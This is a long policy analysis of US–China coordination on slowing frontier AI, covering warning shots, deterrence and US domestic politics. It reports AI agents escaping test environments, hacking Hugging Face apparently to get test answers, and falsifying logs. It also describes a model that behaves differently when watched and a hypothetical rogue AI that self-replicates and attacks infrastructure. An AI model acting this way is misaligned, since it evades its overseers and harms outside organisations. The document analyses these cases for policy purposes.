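The government has some access of its own. TVW reports that developers let American intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. But companies use their models internally before releasing them, so a model may have helped build its successor by the time the agencies screen it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control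 has not kept pace with what AI can do. Even a clear warning might not lead to action, since no institution has a mechanism for acting on one, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents.

### How much time would help

Officials who believe alignment is hard also have to believe that a slowdown would make it easier before they have reason to accept one. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent on the present course. If two more years would cut that to 5 percent, a slowdown might be worth a large sacrifice. If the delay would cut it only to 19 percent, they would lose the benefits of faster progress and still face nearly the same risk.

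Officials could also be too optimistic about alignment to want an agreement. American companies are thought to lead Chinese ones by seven months or a little more. If three months of extra work would fix alignment, the United States could do that work and still be ahead. So a joint slowdown appeals mainly to officials who think solving alignment will take longer than the American lead, but not so long that it seems hopeless.

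Kokotajlo's estimate falls in that range. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, partly because developers may have to stop and restart several times as their methods change. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve it even in a decade. He is more hopeful if developers first build trustworthy AI researchers that are about as capable as people, then put huge numbers of them to work on the problem for a few years. Developers would have to align these AI researchers before using them on the harder problem. A slowdown would also have to allow a good deal of further progress, so an official who wanted a complete halt would reject this plan.

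Good news about mitigating misalignment risk makes extra time look more useful, which helps the case for a slowdown, but it also encourages the leading country to think it can manage the risk alone.

### What each government knows about the other

On 8 September, Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. As in the assurance game described earlier, fear of AI would not be enough to overcome that objection. He would also need evidence of what Beijing believes.

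A government's statements about the dangers of AI are weak evidence of what it believes. A country that was behind might exaggerate the danger to make the leading country stop, and the leading country might exaggerate it to keep others from catching up. Chinese state television seemed to be referring to the second possibility when it asked that talks separate a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that "loss of control" has many definitions in China, so the two governments could agree on the phrase while meaning different things by it.

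The Center for American Progress suggests that the United States open talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let Chinese officials ask questions. The briefing would be more believable than a speech because it would reveal something embarrassing about an American company, but it would not prove that Washington had drawn the right conclusion from the incident. Restraint would be better proof, but each government wants proof from the other before it restrains itself.

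Classified evidence makes this harder. The most persuasive test results may describe exactly how a model got past its safeguards, and intelligence agencies would not want to share those details with a rival. Each government could therefore be convinced by evidence it never shows the other.

### Accepting the danger and racing anyway

An official can agree that alignment is hard and still want their country to develop advanced AI first. Imperfect control may be good enough for military purposes, since armed forces already use weapons that sometimes fail. CIA director John Ratcliffe has said of new technologies in general that the agency cannot wait for "a risk-free approach" and has to move fast, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*.

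Evidence that an AI is misaligned is often also evidence that it is capable. The agents that hacked Hugging Face went well beyond their task, but they also broke into a real company's systems. A defence official might be more interested in the hacking ability than in the misalignment. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use an intelligence explosion, a sudden AI-driven acceleration of progress, to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They present this as a danger, but a government could see it as a reason to develop AI faster.

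The argument for racing fails if a system is too unreliable to use, or if a single failure would be fatal. It is strongest for systems slightly better than today's, where mistakes are harmful but survivable. Governments may therefore keep judging the next step worth the risk, even if they would refuse to build superintelligence.

Officials might also respond by bringing AI development under state secrecy, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. In August 1946, while UN negotiators were discussing the Baruch Plan, President Truman signed a law that put nuclear work under a federal commission and restricted sharing information even with Britain, a wartime partner. According to the Center for American Progress, Washington already has a secret system that amounts to licensing frontier models.

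State control would make a slowdown easier in one way, because a president could stop a single government project more easily than several competing companies. But outside scientists could no longer check the work, and Beijing would come to see it as a military programme rather than a commercial one. Researchers might also go to prison for saying the project was unsafe.

### One test result, two governments

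Imagine an American company tests its newest model in isolation. The model follows instructions when it appears to think someone is watching, but often doesn't otherwise. The company sends the full results to Washington and Beijing, and experts in both capitals accept them.

Before the test, Washington put the risk of losing control of a superintelligence at 5 percent if an American company built it first and 15 percent if a Chinese company did. The result leads Washington to double both estimates, to 10 and 30 percent, so being first now seems to lower the risk by 20 percentage points instead of 10. Washington can therefore sincerely call it a safety measure when it classifies the research and tells the company to hurry.

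Chinese companies are behind and have little hope of being first, so the system most likely to escape control is American. Beijing therefore concludes that both countries should slow down, and proposes talks. Because China is behind, Washington sees the proposal as an attempt to catch up.

Both governments understood the test, but they drew opposite conclusions because one is ahead and Washington believes Chinese developers would be less careful. An even more alarming result from the same model could make Washington hurry more. If the result doubled both risk estimates again, being first would seem to lower the risk by 40 points.

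Suppose a second test finds the same fault just as often in a leading Chinese model and in American models trained by different methods. Washington might then put the risk at 30 percent whoever builds superintelligence first. The outlook for the United States would be worse, but being first would no longer make anyone safer. Washington might still race for the other benefits of being first, or because it expected China to race, but it could no longer argue that racing reduced the danger.

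Tests on both countries' models would therefore do more for a slowdown than increasingly alarming results from one company. The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Such tests would show what the models can do, but to support a consensus that alignment is hard, they would also have to show whether developers in either country can make their models obey.

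## Disasters, near misses and fear of the rival

A test result can convince experts without persuading a president or the public. Some people who want a slowdown therefore expect the political will to come from a "warning shot", a harm caused by AI that is serious enough to change policy but still leaves governments able to change it. Fear that a rival is about to win might also lead governments to negotiate, though so far it has mostly made them speed up development.

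### What counts as a warning shot

Strictly speaking, a warning shot is serious harm that an AI system causes without anyone asking it to. This excludes deliberate misuse, in which the system does what a criminal or a hostile government wants. Governments can respond to misuse by keeping AI from such users while developing it as fast as before. An ordinary accident, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine, is also unintended, but it gives little reason to expect something far worse from the next generation of systems.

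Some writers define "warning shot" more broadly. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* includes pandemics and cyberattacks that people cause with AI's help, since these could also turn the public against AI.

A harm can also be too large to serve as a warning. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Governments can still learn from the event if regaining control is only extremely costly. The publicly known AI incidents of 2026 do not meet this definition, because the companies could stop their agents. Others use the phrase for much smaller failures. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that without a common definition, people may struggle to recognise early warning shots.

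*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that how people interpret an incident also depends on the explanation they already have in mind. Someone who has never heard that an AI system might evade its developers will see a break-in by AI agents as just another hack.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. They were active in its systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

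Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was not misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is only partly reassuring, because agents that break into a company and cover their tracks are out of their developer's control even if they mean no harm.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested that claim, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

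OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" to the company and the world, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*. Several official responses followed within three months:

- On 4 August, Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records.
- On 10 September, Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, revealed a Senate investigation led by the Republican Josh Hawley.
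- In late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

No government ordered a slowdown. Some companies paused part of their training and then largely resumed it. When Trump and Xi met again in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This agreement restricts one use of AI but not the pace of development.

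Even the incident channel may be less a result of the breach than its timing suggests. The Center for American Progress thinks the incidents gave both governments more reason to talk, but it also describes the September dialogue as a follow-up to a summit in May, two months before the breach.

### Why no slowdown followed

The Hugging Face agents were technically impressive, but the breach did little harm that anyone outside the industry could feel. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that people react more to disruption of their daily lives than to technical sophistication or physical damage. In 2021 criminals forced the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline to suspend operations without touching the pipeline's control systems, and the shutdown led to petrol queues and panic buying. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours,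 but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

More harm might not have convinced the sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent. That is far below the roughly 13 percent at which mutual restraint becomes stable in the game described earlier. But people are poor judges of how they would react to mass death, so the study may understate the effect of a real disaster.

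Investigators also had a specific company to blame. Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's own technical report described several earlier warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If OpenAI's carelessness caused the breach, a more careful company can continue developing AI. The incidents at Anthropic are evidence against this explanation, though people could blame those on carelessness too.

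Remedies narrower than a slowdown were also available. OpenAI promised to isolate its tests better, give its agents less internet access and increase monitoring. California sued the company in November to make it use secure test environments and monitoring systems, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. In Tan's model of the race, liability has to reach twice the loss from a global catastrophe before it removes the incentive to deploy recklessly.

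The main reason no slowdown followed was probably that a narrower remedy, secure testing, was available. If the agents had shut down a hospital, many more people would have demanded action, but secure testing would still have been the obvious first demand because it is cheap and does not need China's consent. A series of smaller incidents might therefore do more to bring about a slowdown than one larger incident, if they continued after companies had tightened their security and so showed that the easy remedy had failed.

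According to California's complaint, another OpenAI agent escaped during training on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. The incident is some evidence that better isolation isn't enough. OpenAI's defenders could fairly reply that its monitoring worked and that it only needed an automatic stop.

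### A biological attack

Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a pathogen, release it in several cities and kill thousands of people. This would be misuse, but it could have a much greater political effect than the incidents of 2026.

Investigators would first have to establish that someone had made the pathogen, then that AI had helped. An outbreak might look natural, as the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests. Even an obvious attack can take years to solve. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI needed almost seven years to name its main suspect.

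An AI company's records might contain the attackers' questions. But companies may keep conversations for long only if their safeguards flagged them as dangerous, and attackers who got past the safeguards may never have triggered them. The attackers could also split their work across several accounts and models, or download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. If they ran that model on their own computers, no company would have a record of their questions.

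If investigators did prove that AI had helped, governments would most likely respond with narrower controls. They could restrict the publication of weights, make companies block questions about pathogens, and require firms that make DNA to order to screen their customers. They would also want AI to design vaccines and detect the next outbreak, so the attack might speed up development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that a severe pandemic could absorb governments' attention while frontier development continued at nearly the same pace.

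A slowdown would make more sense if the narrower controls could not work. Many Chinese models are open-weight and only months behind the American frontier. A dangerous ability that first appears in an American model might therefore be available for download within a year or so, however well the American company guards its model. Officials who believed this would have a reason to limit frontier development, but they would probably try to stop the publication of weights first.

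If terrorists caused a disaster using a Chinese open-weight model, Washington would blame Beijing for letting anyone download it. The United States considered acting against such models in 2026 but held back after American technology companies objected. Those objections would matter much less after a disaster. Beijing could reply that Washington has itself accused Chinese companies of copying American models, which would mean that American companies had developed the dangerous ability first. The two governments might end up restricting each other's models instead of slowing their own development.

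### An infrastructure failure caused by agents

If AI agents pursuing some unrelated task shut down hospitals and water plants across a region, it would be much harder to treat the disaster as a problem of keeping AI from the wrong people, because no human enemy would have ordered it.

Investigators could probably establish what had happened, though not at once. Agents leave detailed traces, and Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from the July breach. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role five days later, which would be a long delay if hospitals had no power. Agents that falsify logs would slow an investigation further, and the victims might not know that AI was responsible. In July 2026, hackers disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and months later it was still unclear whether AI had helped them.

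Finding out why the agents did it would be harder. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) points out that engineers can look for the broken part after a plane crash, but nobody can do a comparable analysis of an AI system. Officials would therefore not know whether the developer's fix had removed the cause.

That uncertainty makes restraint more likely here than after a biological attack. A government could still choose a narrower response, such as forbidding agents from operating near critical systems, requiring a human to approve certain actions, or paying for AI that defends infrastructure against other AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers defensive AI the most likely response to cyberattacks. If the attacks continued, the public might lose patience with that approach, and governments might then turn from restricting deployment to limiting development.

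The greatest danger is that a government mistakes such an accident for an attack. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that a break-in by American AI agents into sensitive Chinese infrastructure was not deliberate. Calling it an accident would not settle the matter, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The AI company's logs would be better evidence, but they might reveal how the agents got in. During a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would be even less inclined to believe Washington. The accident could then turn the two governments against each other instead of uniting them in fear of AI.

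### A scenario that ends in an agreement

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how a disaster might lead to a slowdown. They present this scenario as plausible, but not as their main prediction.

In one scenario, AI systems do a large part of AI research by the late 2020s. Washington and Beijing see the military and economic value, and each merges its AI companies into a national project. One system then escapes, copies itself to rented servers around the world and carries out a cyberattack that disables critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. Other countries help find and delete every copy. Governments conclude that current AI development will probably lead to much greater catastrophes. The United States and China would each like to stop but fear the other would continue, so they agree to limit the size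 of new training runs and to verify each other's compliance.

The outcome depends most on whether governments identify the cause correctly, whether they can delete every copy of the rogue system, and whether either side suspects the other of launching the attack. The death toll matters least, since many disasters kill hundreds of people and change very little. If the rogue system had come from the American project and destroyed only Chinese infrastructure, China would probably suspect the United States of an attack.

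Even if everything went as the story says, the two governments would need verification. Suppose that, in the game described earlier, the attack raises each government's estimate of the risk from 5 to 15 percent. Each government would then do better by holding back if its rival did the same, but only slightly better. It would have to be about 89 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself.

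In Scher and Thiergart's story, the disaster comes only after AI has taken over much of AI research, which makes verification harder. They expect many of the verification methods they examine to fail once highly capable AI exists, partly because a state could use such AI to defeat them. An earlier warning would come when the methods were more likely to work, but it would probably be less frightening.

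### When the shock is the rival's success

Some shocks would make governments want more AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of AI writing new software for an existing type of drone, which lets one drone defeat ten that run the old software. It predicts that most armed forces would see this as an opportunity. Only governments that knew they were behind would have much reason to want limits. Yet a country that is behind may also speed up, as the United States did in the space race after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 (*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*).

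Fear of China's progress has so far led the United States to restrict chips, with new curbs days before the two countries' leaders met in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A country that fears losing can try to catch up or try to stop the country that is ahead. The best-known theory of how fear of a rival could slow AI is based on the second approach.

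### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out that theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any major power would try to sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival gain lasting dominance through superintelligence. It might hack the project or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. If each side knows this, neither has much to gain from trying for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

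In the game, at a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint is worth 60 to a country and racing against a restrained rival is worth 85. If sabotage would leave the racing country with 30, the threat of it should deter racing once the chance of being found out and sabotaged exceeds about 45 percent.

The rival also has to be willing to carry out the threat. If it lets the other country win, its expected payoff is −10. Suppose sabotage always stops the project. The saboteur gets 50 if no war follows and −200, the same as in an AI catastrophe, if one does. Sabotage is then the better choice only if the chance of war is below 24 percent. If falling behind were worth 25 instead of 0, because nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, the limit would drop to 14.5 percent. So the less a country fears losing the race, the less believable its threat to sabotage the winner.

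Threats of this kind don't depend on trust, which is an advantage between Washington and Beijing. They could also lead to talks, because both sides would want to know what would provoke an attack and because an agreement with inspectors would be safer than relying on spies and saboteurs. Washington and Moscow, for example, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty only after each could destroy the other.

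In another of Scher and Thiergart's stories, a threat leads to an agreement. An American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears an intelligence explosion and threatens war. To avoid war, the United States agrees to slow down and lets China verify that it has. China accepts much less monitoring because it has few chips. China might also get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

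In that story, Beijing threatens war because it has no other way to avoid losing. China is not yet in that position. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to risk nuclear war over a rival's lead. A larger American lead would make the threat more likely, but by then the United States might be only months from building the system China feared.

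### Secrecy, pre-emption and war

The main objection is that a country under threat would hide its project instead of stopping it. Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage requires a project to be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists but open enough for the rival to watch and disrupt it. After the July breach, American companies promised better security, including tighter control over model weights and more monitoring. If it works, it will also hinder Chinese spies, which would weaken the deterrent.

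Large data centres are easy to find, but a government could spread its chips out. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run on 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites. Each site would use about six megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and a government could probably hide a site of that size. They expect distributed training to become practical at an acceptable cost. A rival would then have to find and disable many small sites instead of one large one.

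Secrecy also encourages pre-emption. A government that could sabotage a project today but expects to lose sight of it next year has a reason to strike now. It would have to guess whether the project was a bid for dominance, since a commercial model and a military one can come from the same training run. The target could also mistake an accident for an attack. If a fire or a rogue agent disabled a Chinese data centre, Beijing would have reason to suspect Washington because both sides had threatened sabotage.

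Nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because each side can retaliate after an attack, so neither gains much by striking first. A country whose AI project is sabotaged has no obvious equivalent way to retaliate. If the sabotage succeeds, the attacker may have the only advanced project left, and the victim's best response may be military. For talks to work, the leading country would need a better option than hiding its work, such as a promise that its data centres are safe as long as it keeps to agreed limits. The two governments would also have to agree while each could still see what the other was building.

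## Who in the United States would have to agree

A president who reached a deal with Beijing would still have to get it past people at home who could block it. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at one level, and each bargains at the other with the legislators, interest groups and voters whose support it needs. A government's win-set is all the deals it could get accepted at home, and two governments can agree only on a deal that is in both win-sets.

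In the game described earlier, at a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the two countries have 120 points to divide and a bargaining range of 45. If the last senator whose vote the president needs will accept no less than 70 for the United States, and China's leaders need at least 45, the range shrinks to 5. If the senator insists on 80, there is no deal, although both leaders would prefer many possible deals to a race.

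Putnam also noted that a small win-set can help a negotiator. If Beijing believes the Senate will reject an even split, it may offer more. But Beijing can't easily tell a real constraint from a bluff, and it can claim constraints of its own.

The size of a win-set depends on how bad things look without a deal, which a trigger changes. It also depends on how many people have to approve the deal, which varies with its legal form.

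### What a president could do alone

A president can make promises to another government without asking Congress. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. That agreement covered only what the two governments themselves would do, whereas a slowdown would have to restrain private companies, over which a president has much less power.

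The president can restrict chip exports, set conditions for federal contracts, and demand information. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, that made developers report very large training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. None of these powers clearly lets a president order a company to stop training a model in the United States. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the war, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A company ordered to stop training would probably cite that case first.

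An AI company might argue that a limit on models restricts speech, which the First Amendment protects. A cap on chips would be easier to defend in court than a rule about what a model may learn. Inspections raise a separate problem because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as individuals from unreasonable searches.

This matters only if somebody sues. Companies have already accepted informal limits on releasing their most advanced models, and they might accept informal limits on training as well. A slowdown by executive action could therefore work as long as every major developer went along with it, but any one of them could challenge it in court.

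### What needs Congress

A slowdown with a firmer legal basis would need votes in Congress. The table combines the thresholds in Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) with the latest seat counts in Reuters' *Democrats won big in the midterms*. Those counts give Democrats 56 senators and 257 House members from January 2027, with a few House races still open.

| Route | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
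|---|---|---|
| Executive action | None | None |
| Law that the president signs | 60 senators, a House majority | 4 senators |
| Law over the president's veto | 67 senators, 290 House members | 11 senators, about 33 House members |
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 senators |

Only the president can negotiate with Beijing. Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress could impose a slowdown on American companies over his veto, but they could not get anything from China in return. Trump can therefore block a coordinated slowdown until January 2029, whatever Congress does.

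A president could also submit a deal to both chambers of Congress as an ordinary law. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with a temporary freeze on missile launchers. The chambers approved it but asked that any later treaty not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. Senators would probably make a similar demand about the American lead in AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the nearest precedent for whole-lab inspection, because it lets international inspectors into private American plants. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, and Congress took another year and a half to pass the law that made inspections possible. If an owner refuses entry, inspectors need a warrant, and the president may refuse an inspection he considers a threat to national security. Inspectors who read an AI company's messages and code would learn far more than inspectors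 at a chemical plant. If American law gave the president the same right to refuse inspections of AI companies, Beijing might see little point in the deal.

Congress would have to fund inspectors and research on verification, and it can block cooperation by withholding funds. Since 2011 it has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on most bilateral projects with China.

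### Trump and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump objects to openness as well as to slowing down. According to CBS News, he said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He could therefore reject even a deal that preserved the American lead, since China would want to check that American companies were complying.

The Trump administration has accepted some oversight. In late September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that Trump calls "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The measures include independent evaluations of models and regular meetings on good practice, as El Balad's *استطلاع* reports. All are voluntary, and a company can carry them out without slowing AI development.

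On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to advise him on overseeing AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and has 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027. The report is meant to cover AI risks and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton told an interviewer that "the government is the cop on the beat" and is considering whether to make companies report incidents. He also wants the government to stay informed while "not holding people back", MeriTalk reports.

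Trump's Super Intelligence Force could still bring concern about alignment to the president. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force used its first meeting to ask his science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, so worrying findings would directly reach people Trump listens to. But the advisers may treat control as a matter of better testing and clearer liability, which is how Clayton talks about it in public.

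### Congress after the midterms

Voters elected large Democratic majorities in November, but Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, doesn't think AI decided many votes outside some local races. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), he still expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI in the first months of 2027. He thinks it will go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and require tests and government approval for the most powerful models. He also thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition.

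Hashim was writing the morning after the election. Less than three weeks later, the Republican senator John Boozman told Reuters that Trump remained "a powerful force" and that he didn't expect Congress to override any of his vetoes.

A law requiring companies to get government approval for AI models could matter a good deal for a later slowdown, depending on when they needed the approval. If they needed it before training a model, a president could slow development by withholding it, and would have the authority from Congress that Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills in 1952. If they needed it only before release, they could keep building stronger models for their own use.

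The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects bills on model safety, incident reporting, "kill switches", job displacement and children's use of chatbots, among other things. Nothing on its list would make American restraint conditional on China's, and one item, tighter export controls on chips, would slow only China. WilmerHale adds that a serious cyberattack using AI could let lawmakers pursue more sweeping measures.

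Some newly elected progressives want a moratorium on new data centres. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that forty-three cities voted to restrict them. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned expansion. But Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expect strong spending on AI in 2027. If local voters did hold back American data centres, Beijing would get part of what it wants without promising anything, and Washington would have less to offer in a negotiation.

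### What the industry's money bought

Two political groups with money from the technology industry fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. According to NDTV Profit, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed.

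The win rates are weak evidence of either group's influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Its biggest success came in a New York primary, where it helped defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, although Public First spent almost twice as much to support him. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), a closely linked group put $4.8 million into a South Carolina Senate race that the Republican lost in the general election.

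Money helps more with blocking a law than with passing one, because a bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, and its opponents need to stop it only once. Even if Leading the Future has failed to persuade voters, it may still have enough allies in the Senate to stop or weaken a bill. Public First's candidates ran on regulation, so their victories can't be counted as votes for a slowdown.

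### What the companies' support is worth

Companies have no formal veto, but they can sue, lobby and threaten to cut investment. Some say they would welcome a slower pace. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated development. Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination within the industry, then cooperation between governments. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that it was time to pace development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

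Companies risk little by making these statements while no government is offering a joint slowdown. Suppose a company would lose 100 units of value from a slowdown and gain 2 in public goodwill by endorsing one. Even if it secretly opposes a slowdown, it benefits from the endorsement unless that raises the chance of a slowdown by more than two percentage points. With Trump opposed, one company's endorsement probably changes that chance by much less.

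Support that requires no sacrifice can still be sincere. A company that fears its own technology but can't risk stopping alone has good reason to ask for a rule that also binds its rivals. But a company that wants the goodwill could make the same statements, so it makes more sense to look at what each has given up.

The companies lost some development time when they paused work in 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported that it stopped more work after another incident in September. Anthropic delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks, about a fifth of the estimated seven-month American lead. But these pauses were mostly responses to security problems, and a company that only wanted to avoid lawsuits might have done the same. Each company also decided for itself when to resume. The pauses are decent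 evidence that the companies will accept a short delay to fix a known fault, but weak evidence that they would accept a long one on a government's schedule.

Political donations are also mixed evidence. Anthropic funded Public First, which supports regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million of his own money to Leading the Future in the same year that his company endorsed the employees' letter. NDTV Profit reports that he dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. His reversal is better evidence of the employees' influence than the letter, which they could sign at little risk once their employers had endorsed it.

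Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. He argues that each developer can judge when to wait. That would be reasonable if the only danger were releasing a faulty product, but the argument is much weaker if competition makes each company wait less than it should. He also has a commercial reason to object, since a freeze at today's level would keep Meta behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies have a commercial reason for their support, since the freeze would protect their positions.

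Investors would be harder to win over because many have paid for growth that a slowdown would postpone. The president would also hear about a fall in share prices within hours, long before anyone could show that the slowdown had made AI safer.

A bill that capped AI training whenever the president certified that China was doing the same would be a clear test of whether AI companies support a coordinated slowdown. Supporting the bill would make a real limit more likely, so a company that liked the idea only in the abstract would start to find faults in the text.

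### What voters say when the question changes

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said the pace was "about right" and 8 percent said it was "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans answered "too fast". But 39 percent of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a candidate who promised to slow it down might not gain much.

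Support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered. A Politico poll found 48 percent for pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 31 percent for continuing, as The Blaze reports. In a Quinnipiac poll that also offered a slowdown, 30 percent wanted a pause until developers' systems could be assessed for safety, 47 percent wanted to slow down for the same purpose, 14 percent preferred the current pace and 5 percent a faster one, according to El Balad. Many people who would choose a pause over continuing apparently prefer a slowdown when that is an option.

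Mentioning China reduces support for caution, though usually not below half. In an April 2026 Change Research survey, a majority of registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, the share who wanted the fastest possible development rose from 19 to 33 percent after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI.

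CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September, found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it, but that most also want the United States to develop it faster than China does. The United States can do both only if China slows down too or is already far behind, and Americans don't seem to think China is far behind. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that more Americans thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was.

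Many Americans who find economic arguments against AI regulation convincing still support some regulation. In August 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults whether certain AI programs should have to pass tests before general use. The questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, first presented five arguments on each side. Sixty percent found it convincing that the rule would raise prices and hurt innovation, and 84 percent found it convincing that caution was better "even if it means slowing down some innovation". After considering the arguments, 79 percent favoured the tests. These would apply to programs that decide on matters such as loans or medical claims, so the result is better evidence of support for regulating deployment than for slowing development.

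In the 2024 poll, 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an international agreement limiting AI. The figure was 82 percent among Republicans and 66 percent among Democrats. They might still support a treaty with strict inspections. But none of the questions above mentions Chinese inspectors in American companies, and support could fall a long way once opponents brought them up.

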